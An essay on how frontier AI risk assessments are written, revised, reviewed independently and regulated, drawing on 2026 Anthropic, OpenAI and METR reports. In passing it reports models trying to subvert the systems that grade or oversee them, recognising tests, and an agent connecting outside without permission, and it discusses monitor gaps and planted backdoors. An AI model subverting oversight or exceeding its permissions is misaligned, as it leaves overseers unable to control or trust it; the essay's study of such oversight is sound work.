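No step of the argument has changed, but the risk is almost four times as high and the agent is over the limit. With numbers, the managers can see that all of the increase comes from doubt about the argument, and can ask what would reduce that doubt. Anthropic's rating changed by one word, so readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The two ratings also differ in scope, because Anthropic excluded honest mistakes from the threat before giving the second one.

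Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and adds that it follows from one of Anthropic's own claims. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If the total includes that risk, the total can't be "very low", because it can't be smaller than one of its parts. Such inconsistencies are easy to miss when risks are rated with labels. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on a security blog, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", although the February summary had said "very low".

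On automated research, Anthropic was more explicit about its confidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes it as less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Readers can see from this why its confidence fell, and that tests able to register further improvements would restore it.

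Anthropic also published a review of the misalignment section by Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, which had access to internal messages and code. The model noted its own conflict of interest and wrote that people inside the company had disagreed about the higher rating, and that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the section without addressing them in more detail. A model's review of its own risks is weak evidence of safety, but a company that accepts the review's criticisms should correct the text.

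In October Anthropic described some of the same dangers to investors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company warned in its share-offering documents that monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour, and that models have tried to subvert the systems that grade or oversee them. These warnings are gloomier than "low" but no easier to check, because a statement that something "could" happen is not contradicted if it doesn't happen. Companies also write such warnings partly to protect themselves in court.

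### A procedure for revising the assessment

The failures of 2026 suggest what the company should write down before it connects the agent. It starts with the assumptions that the conclusion depends on, and gives each a trigger, an observation that obliges it to act:

| Assumption | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment has no route to the internet | Any outside connection, or news that another developer's models got out | Stop the tests that day and search all past runs |
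| The company has vetted everyone who uses the agent without filters | One person whom it has not vetted | Suspend the access and restate the last verdict |
| An engineer reads every change before it goes live | More than 2% of changes in a month go live unread | Recalculate how many backdoors the safeguards miss |
| The agent's written reasoning shows what it is doing | One case where the reasoning and the actions conflict | Stop counting the monitor that reads the reasoning as a safeguard |

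Anthropic has come close to doing this. In February it wrote that serious sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Whether that met the condition depends on how closely people were checking the code, and nobody can measure "very little" oversight. Similarly, Anthropic's August report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale. Each would become a trigger for revising the conclusion if Anthropic specified what to measure and set a numerical threshold.

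A trigger is useless if the monitoring it depends on isn't working, as happened on the contractors' platforms. Each month, the company should therefore use every route to the agent to send a harmless test request that the filters ought to block, and confirm that someone sees the flag. One such request in the first month would have exposed Anthropic's monitoring gap ten months earlier.

Next come predictions with dates. Suppose the company made four in March and scored them in September with the Brier score, which squares each error (an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if not):

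| Prediction for 1 March to 31 August | Probability | Did it come true? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reviewer catches the agent exposing data between 12 and 36 times | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Engineers find at least 40 of 50 planted backdoors | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| At least 98% of changes get a human review | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The agent never connects to an outside system without permission | 95% | No | 0.90 |

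The average score is 0.26, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the company did slightly worse than that, even though three of its four predictions came true. Four predictions are too few to judge an assessor by, but the table shows where the company was most confident and most wrong, and the safety case should be reopened because of the failed prediction.

Finally, the company keeps its mistakes visible. METR (2026) did this in March when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed in October that they had made minor changes to their review after comments from Anthropic, but had not changed any conclusions. A correction also belongs at the top of the document it corrects, because someone may find Anthropic's July account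 of the break-ins and never see the one from September.

Being this candid is increasingly risky for developers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. A lawyer for any of them could reasonably advise against publishing a figure like 1 in 5,000 or a table of failed predictions. Readers also discourage disclosure if they hold corrections against the company that makes them, since a developer that never searches its transcripts will have nothing to correct and will look better. Mowshowitz, however, thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to disclose them all.

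## Independent review and what regulators can require

The engineers who wrote the safety case for the company's code agent want the agent connected. They chose which tests to run, which experts to ask and which objections to include. Even if they were scrupulous, a manager reading the safety case can't see the tests they never thought of. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should therefore check the case.

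Frontier developers need independent review more because their revenue depends on releasing their systems. Karnofsky has described how much pressure this put on Anthropic's own findings. Developers also cut trade secrets from the risk assessments they publish. Many of these cuts are legitimate, but a cut can also remove the weakest part of an argument, and only someone who has read the full version can tell whether it did.

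### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers first need access to more than the finished model. A reviewer who can only send it prompts can repeat some of the developer's tests, but would never have learned that contractors were using Anthropic's models with the filters off. METR lists two exercises in which deeper access exposed weaknesses that nobody had known about. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

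A reviewer also has to be able to check what the developer's staff say. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. The remedy is to let the reviewer choose the evidence. Suppose a developer's engineers claim that a human reads every code change. If 5% of changes actually go live unread, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one unread change, whereas engineers choosing the sample could pick 60 that were all read.

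Reviewers with the right expertise are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Even capable reviewers work with the same immature science as the developers, so they can remove bias from a weak test without making it a better test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explains that results get less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to many agents working together.

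A reviewer's independence depends partly on how it is funded. METR accepts no payment for its reviews, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments, so it does not rely on developers' fees to operate. It still needs developers to grant it access, and a developer that dislikes one review can refuse another.

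Developers reasonably worry that a reviewer with their secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a reviewer that holds unreleased research needs security close to the developer's own.

### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report

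METR reviewed how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report treated automated research by Claude Opus 4.6. The review shows how much a capable reviewer can accomplish under a voluntary arrangement.

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished supplement that included an internal review of the report and details of the staff survey. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April, then published the review on 8 May.

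For each major claim, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning held up, and whether the claim was true. This let it agree that the risk was very low while finding the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Besides the flaws in the survey, METR objected that Anthropic had not shown why automation of AI research would come before dangerous automation in other sciences. It was also unsure whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

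METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it automating a risky field of science.

That second piece of evidence is a fairly good indication of the model's ability. Thousands of skilled people were trying to get as much work as possible out of Opus 4.6, and some of them would probably have noticed if it could replace a research team. It would be much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, for the same reason that 24 safe shuttle flights were. It also existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have alerted METR to a danger before release.

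The review therefore came too late to affect the release. It took nine weeks, and by the time it appeared Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's reviews of the August report were no quicker. Mowshowitz notes that this report described the situation on 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date, and its review of the automated research section 113 days after.

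A reviewer could start while the developer is still testing, and the two could agree beforehand on what evidence would suffice. METR already evaluates some models before release, but testing a model is a smaller job than checking a company's whole argument about it. If a full review takes nine weeks and a developer releases a model every two months, the developer has to wait for the reviewer, or the reviewer has to work inside the company from the start.

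The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. Anthropic could require METR to remove sensitive information and, because the arrangement was a pilot, could also veto publication. Anthropic used neither power, and METR published harsh criticism. METR was also free to tell people throughout that it was doing the review, so a veto would have embarrassed Anthropic. Still, a reviewer who knows that the developer can block publication may soften criticism without being asked, and readers cannot detect this. METR wants future agreements to allow the developer to require redactions but not to veto publication.

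METR published two versions of its findings. The updated version drops a significant objection about the miscounted survey answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR recommends reading the original version, which is good advice because a review should describe the document the developer actually published.

### When the reviewer cannot publish the evidence

METR's pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in one respect, because none of the four could veto the public report. But any company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company withdrew because it disliked what METR found, which is the same problem as letting an assessor choose which test to report.

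METR was unusually frank about how its need for good working relationships with developers subtly influenced what it published. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings. A regulator with a legal right to the documents would have had less need for tact and might have published a comparison of the companies.

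Another limit of independent review is that the public may not see all the evidence. METR staff worked for 11 weeks on their November study of research at Anthropic and could publish their overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted evidence. Its stated aim was to withhold information that would help other developers, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. METR added that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

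Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would help a rival. The same reason will apply to most of the evidence that matters. One answer is tiered disclosure, which Jackson and colleagues recommend. The public would get the conclusion and a description of what was withheld, and a regulator with secure premises would get everything.

The study also led to a disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Because Anthropic set the threshold and makes the final decision on what it means, no outside reviewer has the authority to settle the disagreement.

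Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review by the time the August report came out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI in signing a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that the accord is voluntary and signalled that no federal regulation would follow for now.

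Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. These evaluators compete with Accenture and so have an interest in the matter, but they are right, because financial auditors learned long ago that a firm hoping to sell consulting to a client finds it harder to fail the client's accounts.

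Anthropic and OpenAI promised editorial freedom, but according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. The parties also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but so few organisations are qualified that it could leave some developers with nobody to review them.

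The agreements that followed differ widely:

| Arrangement | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| SecureBio and others at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Anthropic, whose permission they need |
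| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The first row comes close to what Amodei promised. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may explain what Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. But Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

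The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that the projects are short, that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will be closer to a contractor than an auditor because it will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

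Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The restriction matters because employees are often the first to know that a safeguard isn't working. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know firsthand how such a collaboration works.

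### What the laws require

A law can give reviewers rights that do not depend on the developer's invitation, but the laws passed so far mostly require developers to assess themselves and disclose the results. These laws apply to the developers of the most capable models, so the company with the code agent would benefit from the published documents but would not have to write its own.

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules. Signing it is voluntary, but it helps developers meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign must model how serious harms could come about, estimate the risk, and define measurable risk tiers with a safety margin before deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it before going ahead.

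California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment before releasing a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach and adds a state oversight office.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
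|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The developer, plus qualified outside evaluators in most cases | The developer, which must disclose any use of outside evaluators | The developer |
| Criterion | Risk tiers that the developer defines and justifies | Thresholds in the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework |
| Who sees the result | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries | The public; a state emergency office gets summaries about internal use | The public and the new state office |
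| What follows from a bad result | The developer must not proceed; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No duty to stop; up to $1 million per violation for false statements, missing reports or breaking the framework | No duty to stop; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

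In all three, the developer writes the criterion. The American laws also don't penalize the risk itself. A developer in California can honestly report a high risk and still comply if it follows its framework, but breaking the framework is a violation even if the reported risk is low. This encourages honesty about the risk, but it also encourages vague frameworks, because specific commitments are easier to violate. In the list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin complains that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal use.

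The penalties differ greatly. A fine of 3% of yearly sales would be $1.5 billion for a developer with sales of $50 billion. A fine of $1 million is less than a millionth of the valuation Anthropic hoped for when it went public. American developers have more to fear from lawsuits and investigations under older laws, such as the Federal Trade Commission's probe of the industry.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the European and Californian rules, shows how much these laws let the developer decide. Like California's law, it covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a billion-dollar breach of the kind the code agent might cause would be near its lower limit. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework covers only much larger harms, yet OpenAI defines its top tier for hacking in almost the same way in both documents. The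 tiers describe what a model can do, and nobody has shown which level of ability corresponds to which amount of harm.

The same document usefully commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. A regulator could later check whether any of those conditions had occurred. However, OpenAI still makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a tier, and its tiers for manipulation and for most kinds of loss of control remain exploratory.

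Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits starting in 2028. An auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test or misreported a result, which a regulator reading only the developer's summary cannot. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own framework will pass one that carefully follows a weak framework. California's legislature has passed two bills concerning auditors. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Both bills were on their way to the governor when Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for them in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

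Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public policy, also wants mandatory national rules and acknowledges that frontier developers now largely set their own rules. National rules could be weaker than the state laws they replace. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz found good provisions in it but did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

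### Disclosure, audit or approval

Regulators can make developers publish their assessments, make them submit to audits, or forbid release until a regulator approves. These approaches differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is poor.

Disclosure is useful even when nobody agrees on the right way to assess risk. Most of the criticism of Anthropic's and OpenAI's assessments described so far was possible only because the companies had published them, and some of it led to corrections. Disclosure also costs little and does not require the government to judge the science. Its main weakness is that a developer can publish a frightening assessment and still release the model the same day. It also exposes the most candid developers to the most criticism.

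An auditor can check facts about a developer's process without a theory of neural networks, such as whether the developer wrote its criteria before testing, whether the test environment was sealed off, and whether anyone sees the flags when a filter blocks a request. Asking those questions would have exposed several of the failures of 2026 before they did any harm. But a well-documented process can still lead to a wrong conclusion, as it did with the Nimrod. In its updated review, METR found no fault with how Anthropic had presented its evidence but found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning, which an audit of the paperwork alone would have missed. Auditors therefore need to examine the argument too, and someone other than the developer should choose them.

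Approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell wants. It is the only one of the three that is certain to apply before release, and it gives developers a commercial reason to fund the missing science. Under such a rule, METR's verdict on the February report would have led the regulator to refuse approval until Anthropic produced better evidence, even though METR thought the risk was very low. People who favour approval should accept that consequence, because a regulator that approves a system on the grounds that the developer's conclusion is probably right takes the burden of proof off the developer again.

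The usual objection is that regulators have no agreed method to enforce. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what good risk modelling for AI involves, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the practices now emerging may undermine established risk management. With a poor method, a regulator can hold back many safe models for each unsafe one it stops. Suppose 100 models come up for approval and 5 are unsafe. If the regulator's test passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, it stops 4 unsafe models and holds back 9 or 10 safe ones, about 2.4 for each unsafe one. If the test passes 60% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones, it holds back about 15 safe models for each unsafe one it stops, compared with 19 if the regulator refused models at random.

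With a poor test, then, approval is barely better than chance, and is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does more than 15 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. That is easy to believe of a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but not of one that sometimes deletes files. The objection therefore justifies limiting approval to the gravest harms, but not ruling it out. It also applies less to audits, because much of what an auditor checks does not depend on the disputed methods.

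For now, regulators should require audits of every frontier developer and disclosure of the results, but require approval only for models that may have crossed a threshold for catastrophic harm. Approval would have to cover internal use as well as release, because the break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The difficulty is deciding when a model needs approval. If the developer decides, it comes under the pressure that Karnofsky described. An outside body should decide instead, and when the evidence is inconclusive it should treat the model as needing approval. OpenAI did this voluntarily with Astra in August 2026, which took a few extra weeks.
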